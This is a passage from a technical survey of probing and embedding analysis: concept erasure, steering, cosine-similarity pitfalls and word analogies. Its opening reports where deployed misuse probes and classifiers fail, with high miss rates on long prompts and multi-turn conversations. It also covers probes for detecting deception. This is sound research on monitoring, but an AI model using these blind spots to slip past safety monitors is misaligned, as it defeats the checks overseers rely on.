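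Results from deployed systems concern misuse rather than deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were all short, but some test prompts had close to a million tokens. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. A variant is trained the same way but then uses the highest moving average of the token scores. The probe they selected for further work weights the tokens within short windows and takes the highest window score.

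| | Linear, averaged | Linear, moving average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless multi-turn talk about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

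The averaged probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over a million tokens. The direction itself still worked on long prompts when the probe used a moving average, though this variant produced many more false alarms. The failure to transfer therefore came mainly from the rule for combining the tokens' scores. These experiments informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

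Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high if every alarm blocks a user. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack. In a million prompts, the averaged probe would catch about 86 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,500 false alarms.

Developers therefore use a probe to decide which conversations to send to a classifier that needs more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of real traffic, the linear probe passed about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed in that traffic. In an offline test, a similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4 percent of recorded attacks when false alarms were held to 0.1 percent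 on a set of ordinary conversations. That probe read all of the model's layers at once and performed worse when it read fewer.

A monitor can be right about new conversations without reading anything the model uses, so use has to be tested separately.

### Erasing a concept

One way to test whether a model uses a concept is to delete the concept from its hidden states and continue the forward pass. It is hard to do this without deleting other information too.

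Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts with an ordinary linear probe. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. The method removes each embedding's component along w:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Removing a probe's direction from the embeddings makes that probe give every text the same score. A new probe trained on the altered embeddings can often still detect the concept along another direction, so the analyst removes that direction too and repeats the process until new probes do no better than chance.

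One round of INLP doesn't remove all the sentiment from the imaginary film reviews in the section on fitting probes, where the class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and length affected both coordinates. The LDA probe, which was right 95 percent of the time, points along (0.78, −0.62). After INLP removes that direction, the class averages still differ along the remaining one, and a new probe is right 68 percent of the time. Because these embeddings have only two dimensions, a second round removes everything that is left, including the length as well as the sentiment.

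LEACE avoids the repetition and most of the damage. It whitens the embeddings, removes the directions in which they covary with the labels, and undoes the whitening. If μ is the average embedding, W the whitening matrix, W⁺ its (pseudo)inverse and P the projection onto those directions, the erased embedding is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

For a concept with two classes this simplifies. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference in means and w = Σ⁻¹δ the LDA weights. Then

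h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

LEACE thus uses the LDA direction to estimate how much of the concept an embedding contains, and subtracts that amount along the difference in means. If the classes are equally common, the positive average is μ + δ/2, so the fraction in brackets is ½ and the erased average is μ. Erasure also moves the negative average to μ.

When all classes have the same average embedding, no linear probe can achieve a lower logistic loss than one that ignores the embedding. Logistic loss is a convex function of the probe's score, so replacing every score in a class with the class's average score never raises the average loss. Because the probe is linear, equal average embeddings produce equal average scores, so this replacement gives every text the same score. The same argument holds for every convex loss. Among all maps of the form Ah + b that make the class averages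 equal, where h is the embedding, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

In the film example, it replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second and leaves the second unchanged. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to zero. The length of the review can still be recovered from the embedding.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they might still recover the concept. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages. Even so, in the BERT experiment by Naowarat and colleagues, a new probe recovered almost no gender information after LEACE was applied.

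Amnesic probing erases a concept to test whether the model uses it. The analyst runs the model up to some layer, erases the concept from the hidden states there, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original. Deleting any directions can degrade the output, so a control run deletes the same number of random directions. The part-of-speech experiment from the first section used this method, and a high probe score there did not guarantee that erasure would have a large effect.

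Removing a concept can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that concept, because the removal can damage other information. Suppose the layer after the film-review embeddings depends only on the second coordinate. The model then doesn't use sentiment, although a probe detects it with 95 percent accuracy. LEACE doesn't change the second coordinate, so the output correctly stays the same. One round of INLP moves a short positive review from (−0.5, −1.5) to (−0.93, −1.16), which changes the output. An analyst might conclude that the model uses sentiment, when the output changed because INLP damaged the information about length.

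An erasure test can also miss a concept that the model uses. If the analyst erases sentiment from only the last token, later layers may copy it back from earlier tokens. An unchanged output is convincing evidence that the model doesn't use the concept only if the concept stays unreadable in later layers.

### Adding a vector

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

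h′ = h + αv

If v represents sentiment and the model uses it, adding αv with a positive α should make the model treat the text as more positive. Lee and colleagues list measuring a concept with a probe and changing it by adding a vector as separate versions of the linear representation hypothesis, and a direction can pass one of these tests but fail the other.

Bajwa and Poesio ran both tests on the same directions. They scaled each vector so that α = 1 covers the gap between the average hidden states with and without the behaviour. The model then read a transcript without the behaviour, for example an honest one, and answered YES or NO to whether the behaviour was present. If D is the probability of YES minus the probability of NO, the effect of steering is

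(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

The effect is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if the model judges the steered transcript like one that really shows the behaviour. The table gives the effect at α = 2 for vectors from hidden states averaged over tokens and for logistic regression with the same averaging.

| Test data | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, same kind as in training | 1.53 | 0.13 |
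| Deception, new scenarios | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 |

For both behaviours, the logistic probe was the better detector on new data, with an AUC of 0.722 on the pooled deception sets and 0.774 on the real conversations. But adding its direction had little effect on the model's judgement, and in the new deception scenarios it shifted that judgement the wrong way. As in the film example, adding a classifier's weights can change more than the concept. A weak effect from the logistic direction is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the concept.

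The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. The high-stakes probe worked best at layer 20 of 32, but steering had the largest effect at layers 6 to 10. By layer 20, the model may already have mostly finished using the information. The comparison slightly favours the difference in means, which Bajwa and Poesio used to choose the layers.

Changing the model's judgement of a transcript did not usually change its behaviour. When the model wrote its own replies to the new deception scenarios, steering hardly changed how deceptive another language model rated them. In real conversations, the average high-stakes rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10 at α = 2, even though the effect on the model's YES-or-NO answers was 1.34.

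Strong steering also damaged the text. In the same conversations, the coherence rating fell from 7.21 at α = −2 to 3.92 at α = 2. The hidden states had presumably moved outside the range that later layers normally receive, and a model's behaviour there is weak evidence of how it processes ordinary text. In the test of agreement with false claims, steering at α = 1 raised the average rating for the behaviour from about 1 to 9.71, but coherence fell to 2.88, and the model's own YES-or-NO judgement moved in the opposite direction to the behaviour rating. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody checked the rating model against human judges.

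### Swapping in a real hidden state

An analyst can avoid creating unnatural hidden states by replacing a hidden state with one that the model produced on another prompt. *The Geometry of Truth* gave Llama-2 13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was TRUE or FALSE. It then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", copied one hidden state at a time from this run into the original run, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE.

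Three groups of states had a large effect: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model had already formed its verdict. A state at the city's name probably encodes only "Toronto", and the model computes the verdict from it later. The states at the end of the statement are better candidates for a representation of truth, which is why *The Geometry of Truth* fitted its probes there. But copying a state transfers everything that differs between the two runs, including the close association between Toronto and Canada.

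Steering can have the same flaw. If the direction comes from the plain city statements, it is t + a, and adding it strengthens both truth and association. The verdict may then move towards TRUE even if the model relies only on association. Negated statements can distinguish the two explanations, because more association should push the verdict on them towards FALSE. If a direction moves the verdict towards TRUE on both plain and negated statements, and by more than random vectors of the same length do, that is much better evidence that the model uses truth.

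## Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity

Unlike a probe, cosine similarity needs no labelled examples, which is one reason search engines and programs that remove duplicate texts rely on it. But whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on the embedding model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

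### Two random directions

The simplest baseline for cosine similarity is the cosine between two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis doesn't change the angle between them, so the cosine equals the first coordinate of the second vector. By symmetry, that coordinate averages 0. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

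The cosine similarity between two random vectors with 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.036. About 95 percent of such cosines lie between −0.07 and 0.07, and the largest of a million would be about 0.18. The embeddings in *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) have up to 4,096 coordinates, for which the standard deviation is 0.016.

This range is too narrow for real embeddings, even after subtracting their average, because they vary much more along some directions than others. If their covariance matrix is Σ, the standard deviation of the cosine between two unrelated embeddings is roughly

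√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ) = 1/√d_eff

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal and d_eff, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions the embeddings effectively fill. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this ratio for 19 models. The sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base has 768 coordinates but effectively fills about 170 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.077. A cosine of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations above zero by the first calculation and only 1.3 by the second.

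### Why unrelated words can score high

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if embeddings pointed equally in all directions. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, came close to 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy.

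Anisotropy can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose the embeddings of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, while those of random words in the same layer average 0.99. The occurrences of "dog" are then less similar to each other than random words are, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the measured similarity.

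One cause is a component that all embeddings share. If each embedding is the sum of a common vector μ and an unrelated individual part of typical length s, the cosine between two of them is about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + s²)

When the shared component μ is twice as long as each text's individual part, unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A shared component raises all the cosines but doesn't necessarily change their order much.

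Another cause is variation concentrated in a few directions, which an average cosine cannot distinguish from a component shared by all the embeddings. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the average embedding and measured the share of variance along the first principal component. By this measure, text-generating models were most anisotropic in their middle layers, whereas Ethayarajh's average cosine for GPT-2 was highest in the last layer.

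### When one coordinate decides the result

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so an analyst can compute how much each coordinate contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these contributions for random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then deleted the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

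| Embeddings | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Variation explained without top 1 | Without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other coordinates add up to about 460. If two tokens both have the value 180 there, their cosine similarity is between 0.97 and 1, even if they have opposite values on all the other coordinates.

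A large coordinate that is the same in every embedding would only raise the cosines, but one that varies can also change which texts count as similar. Suppose the first of three coordinates depends on punctuation and the other two on meaning. A query has the embedding (10, 2, 1), a text with the same meaning has (2, 2, 1), and an unrelated text has (10, −1, 2). The cosine with the query is 25/30.7 = 0.81 for the text with the same meaning and 100/105 = 0.95 for the unrelated text, so a search would rank the unrelated text first. Without the first coordinate, the cosine is 1 for the text with the same meaning and 0 for the unrelated text.

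Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates in real models often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. They also set coordinates to zero and measured the change in the models' word predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosines had almost no effect on the predictions. The cosines in those layers therefore mostly reflected information that the models hardly used. (The section "When single coordinates do carry meaning" covers how such coordinates arise.)

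The cause is that one direction has too much of the variance. This direction need not be a single coordinate, because rotating the embeddings would spread the large values over all the coordinates without changing any cosine.

### Current embedding models

Parupudi's measurements include base language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and models trained for similarity, such as E5, BGE and all-mpnet.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
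|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on seven sets of labelled sentence pairs, using embeddings from 19 models. In nine of the models, one coordinate accounted for more than 1 percent of the variance. For these nine, cosine's rank correlation with the labels averaged only 0.324, and comparing coordinates by rank instead of value raised it by 0.053. For the other ten, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.001. The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted these gains better than the average cosine did.

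Dominant coordinates are therefore still a problem in hidden states from a base language model, but much less so in embeddings from a model trained for similarity. E5-Mistral is an exception, since it was trained for similarity but still has 2.6 percent of the variance in one coordinate.

E5-large has the opposite combination, with evenly spread variance and high cosines between all texts. In the online discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of an E5 model reported cosines of 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 for "here" and the nonsense string "ajkshdk". Hugging Face's *e5 large* page explains that scores between 0.7 and 1 are expected because the developers set τ, the constant in the contrastive loss, to only 0.01.

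A short calculation shows why the loss allows this. Take embeddings h of length 1 and add one coordinate that is the same for every text:

h′ = (√0.3 h, √0.7)

The new embeddings also have length 1, and every cosine c becomes 0.7 + 0.3c. Unrelated texts that scored 0 now score 0.7. In the contrastive loss, the constant 0.7 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, as *UniCLIP* (2022) notes for any constant offset. Multiplying τ by 0.3 cancels the factor 0.3. The crowded embeddings with τ = 0.01 therefore have the same loss as the spread-out ones with τ = 0.033. A small τ allows the loss to become small without spreading the embeddings out, but it doesn't force them to crowd together.

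A model can still rank pairs well when its cosines are high. Of the six models in Tacheny's comparison, an E5 model had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.864, but it gave 82.6 percent of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs that high, and all-mpnet-base had the lowest share of the six models, at 17.5 percent. A program that treats every pair above 0.8 as equivalent would be right 73 percent of the time with all-mpnet-base and 29 percent with gte-base.

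### Frequent words look less similar than they are

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found an error that a single baseline cannot correct. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. They predicted "same meaning" whenever the cosine between BERT's two embeddings of the word exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54 percent as "same meaning", but the cosine threshold predicted it for only 25 percent.

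The effect remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses and analysed pairs with the same and different meanings separately. Controlling for senses matters because frequent words tend to have more meanings, which could otherwise explain the effect. The effect also appeared between different words in a second dataset with graded ratings.

Frequent words seem to have more scattered embeddings. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues computed the smallest sphere containing the embeddings of ten occurrences of the word. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. This scatter could lower the cosine between occurrences of the same word. If the occurrences vary independently around a centre c by a typical distance r, the formula for a shared component gives an average cosine of about |c|² / (|c|² + r²). This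 average falls from 0.8 when r is half the length of c to 0.5 when the two are equal.

Correcting for frequency is harder than detecting its effect. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosines, the share of variance explained rose only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports a different frequency bias in older static vectors, where words of similar frequency were closer together than their meanings justified. These results may not hold for current models that embed whole sentences, but an analyst who compares common words with rare ones should test for both effects.

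### When training leaves the angles open

Some cosines are arbitrary even before anyone compares them with human ratings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple recommender system. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, and the rows of B are the item embeddings. One common training objective is to minimise

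|X − XABᵀ|² + λ|ABᵀ|²

where |·|² adds up the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the product ABᵀ appears. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

so each column of B can be stretched by any factor if the matching column of A shrinks to compensate. This is a special case of the freedom described in "Which measurements survive a change of axes".

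If the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, the best product has an exact formula:

ABᵀ = V diag(σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)) Vᵀ

The columns of V are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the σᵢ² are its eigenvalues. Since only the product matters, the whole diagonal matrix can go into A, leaving B = V. The rows of V are orthogonal, so the cosine between any two different items is then 0, whatever the users watched.

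Two films are enough to see how much freedom there is. Let XᵀX = [5, 4; 4, 5], so that the films' columns in the data have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the item embeddings can be (a, b)/√2 and (a, −b)/√2 for any positive a and b. Their cosine is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

With λ = 1, dividing the diagonal matrix equally between A and B gives a cosine similarity of 0.29, putting all of it into B gives 0.53, and putting all of it into A gives 0. Choosing a = 1 and b = 2 gives −0.6. All four models make identical predictions.

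The other penalty that Steck and colleagues studied, λ(|XA|² + |B|²), removes this freedom. Stretching a column of B raises one part of the penalty and lowers the other, and only one scale minimises the total. The solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. But the cosines still depend on λ. In the example, the cosine is 1/(2 − λ) for λ between 0 and 1, so it rises from 0.5 to 1 as λ increases. Developers usually choose λ to improve predictions, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

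Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the algebra but blames the training objective. Bouhsine argues that requiring all item embeddings to have length 1 during training rules out an arbitrary stretch, because any D other than I would change the length of at least one embedding. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already affected the angles.

The proof has a gap because it doesn't account for stretching one axis to compensate for shrinking another. With a = b = 1, the two films' embeddings have length 1 and their cosine is 0. With a² = 1.5 and b² = 0.5, they become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this particular stretch, because its length would rise to 1.22. In general, requiring unit length removes the freedom to rescale the axes if there are at least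 as many items as coordinates and their positions are varied enough. Real catalogues usually meet these conditions, so Bouhsine's conclusion is sound for most practical cases.

Text encoders trained on cosines, such as SimCSE, generally don't have this freedom either. But E5 was also trained on cosines, and it shows that such training doesn't give a cosine of 0.8 a fixed meaning. The defence doesn't apply to word2vec vectors or to hidden states from BERT and GPT-2, because those models weren't trained on normalised embeddings.

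### Corrections and what they cost

The easiest correction is to compare each cosine with those of random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs for each layer. The random pairs should come from the collection under study. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found average cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 between invoices with sentence-embedding models of the SBERT family, while four such models averaged at most 0.05 on Parupudi's more varied sentences. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, but invoices also resemble each other more than random sentences do. A baseline makes a score easier to interpret but can't correct how cosine similarity ranks the pairs.

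Tacheny's calibration has the same limitation. It fits an increasing curve that maps each model's cosines to human ratings. After calibration, a threshold of 0.8 was right 79 to 86 percent of the time across all six models. The curves did not transfer well to two datasets with different rating instructions, where three of the models had larger calibration errors than before calibration.

Other corrections change the embeddings themselves. Centring subtracts the average embedding, which removes the component they share. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot between embeddings. The average depends on the collection, so centring a set of medical texts also removes much of what distinguishes them from other texts.

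Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most reliable correction in their tests, helping everywhere except in BERT's early layers. However, it makes the cosines depend on the original axes and gives a coordinate that is mostly noise as much weight as any other.

*All-but-the-Top* (2017) proposed centring the embeddings and then removing their leading principal components u₁ to u_k:

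h′ = (h − μ) − Σᵢ [uᵢ · (h − μ)] uᵢ

The usual suggestion is to remove about d/100 of the leading components, or seven for BERT. The reason, explained in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), is that these components mostly reflect frequency in word vectors. In Parupudi's nine models with a dominant coordinate, removing ten components raised cosine's rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect on the other measures' advantage over cosine. In the ten well-spread models, removing ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because the leading components contained useful information.

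Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. If the covariance matrix is UΛUᵀ, with U orthogonal and Λ diagonal, the whitened embedding is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

Whitening stretches a direction ten times as much as one with a hundred times its variance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that whitening cut the leading directions' share of the embeddings' length from 66–69 percent to 9–27 percent, and that directions with almost no variation dominated instead. Some analysts therefore drop the directions with the least variance, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) does. When applied to word vectors, ordinary whitening counts every word in the vocabulary once, so rare words largely determine the result. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) instead weights words by frequency, and it outperformed its baselines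 on all the models and tasks it tested.

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) tested eight models on seven classification datasets. Whitening lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 11 points, and improved similarity scores for only some models. Whitening can be undone unless directions are dropped, so it need not destroy information. Presumably the classifiers did worse because whitening scaled up the noise in the weak directions until it was as large as the signal.

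Whitening can also change a study's conclusions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) ran ten tests for social bias on embeddings from two contrastively trained models. The tests compare the average cosines between groups of words. Whitening changed the verdict in 7 of the 20 cases, with three significant biases disappearing and four new ones appearing. In one test of associations with health, the effect size went from 1.12 to −0.78. An analyst should therefore use separate data with human ratings to choose a correction before running the test, and report the uncorrected result as well.

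## Reading relations from differences between vectors

Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, but not how they differ. In most models "Paris" is close to "France" and "Tokyo" to "Japan". If France − Paris is nearly the same vector as Japan − Tokyo, that vector may represent the relation between a country and its capital. Researchers have used such differences, called offsets, to solve word analogies, measure gender bias and define concepts in large language models.

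### The analogy test and its excluded words

In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig proposed a test for questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?". It adds the offset a* − a to b and picks the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

answer = argmax_x cos(x, b + a* − a)

For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the sum is king + woman − man, and the expected answer is "queen".

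Most implementations exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped this rule and found that the nearest word was b ("king" in king + woman − man) in 93 percent of cases and a* ("woman") in another 5 percent.

With the rule in place, a question can be easy for reasons unrelated to the offset. Linzen got 70 percent of plurals right by ignoring a and a* and returning the nearest neighbour of b, and 45 percent right by subtracting the offset instead of adding it. Plurals were an extreme case. Across all 14 categories of the standard Google test set, the full method averaged 60 percent in the same word2vec space, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour baseline.

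The rule can also exclude the right answer. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is again "white".

GloVe scored 75 percent on the Google set but under 30 percent on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. A breakdown by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, helps to explain the difference. These are their results for GloVe on BATS:

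| Type of relation | Example | Accuracy, inputs excluded | Accuracy, inputs allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.345 | 0.860 |
| Word formation | home : homeless | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0.237 | 0.710 |
| Facts about the world | Athens : Greece | 28.1% | 12.2% | 0.255 | 0.623 |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.550 |

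BATS gives the four types equal weight, and GloVe does well only on inflection. About a quarter of the Google questions concern capital cities, and most of the rest concern inflection and other relations that word vectors handle comparatively well. The two scores therefore differ largely because the tests cover different relations.

Why does b win so often when the rule is dropped? Rogers and colleagues suspected that offsets are too short to move b to another word. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that the real problem is their direction. Write o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b, where b* is the right answer. If all word vectors have length 1, b* beats b only when

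o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The squared length of o_b is 2 − 2 cos(b, b*), so when the offsets have equal length, the condition holds exactly when the cosine between them is above 0.5. All four averages in the table are below 0.5.

A cosine of 0.25 between offsets could still be evidence of a relation, but it has to be compared with a suitable baseline. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the one from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words within each relation. In word2vec vectors, shuffling lowered the average cosine between offsets from 0.295 to 0.111 for inflection, but only from 0.198 to 0.170 for facts about the world. Their pairing score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so chance is 0.5. By this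 measure, word vectors encode inflection fairly consistently, while much of the apparent regularity in factual relations comes from differences between whole categories of words.

### Why co-occurrence counts produce similar offsets

Word2vec's training objective contains no analogies, so the similarity between offsets must come from the training text. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives a short derivation that starts from a result of Levy and Goldberg.

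Skip-gram's classifier sees k random pairs for every true pair of a word w and a neighbour c. True pairs occur with probability p(w, c) and random ones with probability p(w)p(c), so the best possible odds that a pair is true are p(w, c) / (k p(w)p(c)). In this classifier the dot product w · c is the logarithm of the odds, which gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w)p(c))]

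PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, and it also equals log [p(c | w) / p(c)]. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" cancels both p(c) and k:

(king − queen) · c = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

The offset therefore determines, for every neighbour c, how much likelier c is near "king" than near "queen". These are the ratios that Pennington, Socher and Manning used to motivate GloVe. Suppose "beard" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If the two ratios match in this way for every neighbour, then

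(king − queen − man + woman) · c = 0 for every c

When the neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them, so equal ratios imply that king − queen equals man − woman. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

The derivation assumes that the dot products match PMI exactly, which 300 coordinates can't achieve for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. It also assumes that training draws random neighbours in proportion to their frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the mismatch with PMI was smaller for frequent word pairs. This helps explain which analogies work. On Wikipedia, accuracy was 95.4 percent for questions about well-known capitals, and the median country-capital pair occurred together about 3,400 times. For currencies, accuracy was 9.2 percent and the median pair occurred together 19 times.

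The remaining condition, that "king" differs from "queen" in the same ratios as "man" from "woman", is a claim about language. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term per attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so subtracting their PMIs with any given third word cancels every term except the gender term. Subtracting the PMIs of "man" and "woman" leaves the same term, so the ratios match.

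This model also explains the otherwise surprising finding that accuracy hardly fell when Korchinski and colleagues erased the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts between the two words of each pair in an analogy category, such as "king" and "queen". In the model, gender affects how a word occurs with every other word, so the erased counts are only a tiny part of the evidence for it.

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) explain analogies differently, through paraphrase. By their definition, {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen} if the words found near "king" and "woman" together have the same distribution as those found near "man" and "queen" together. They prove that the vector for "queen" equals king − man + woman plus an error, which depends on how much the two distributions differ and on statistical dependence between the words within each set.

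The proof doesn't show that these errors are small. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured them on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 percent of the word pairs that the BATS analogies require appeared together within a five-word window, yet vectors trained with the same window performed as well as expected. For the pairs that did appear, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million possible pairs by how well they paraphrased the first set. The right pair's average rank was usually in the millions. The attribute model is a better explanation because it doesn't require "king" and "woman" to occur together.

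The model is still an idealisation. Korchinski and colleagues note that many words, such as "bank", have several meanings and that real attributes are not independent. This is consistent with an average cosine between offsets of 0.3 rather than 1.

### Gender directions and association tests

The most influential use of offsets has been to measure social bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took word2vec vectors trained on Google News, scaled them to length 1 and measured each word's association with gender as

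w · (he − she)

The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. Simple counts can give the opposite impression. "Male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to mention what they find unusual, but the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

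These scores are better evidence of bias than the analogy in the paper's title. A standard analogy search excludes the input words, so it can't return "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", even if the vectors are unbiased.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares groups of words instead. It adapts a psychological test of people's automatic associations. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example with two sets of target words, X (math, algebra) and Y (poetry, literature), and two sets of attribute words, A (male, man) and B (female, woman). The association of a word w is

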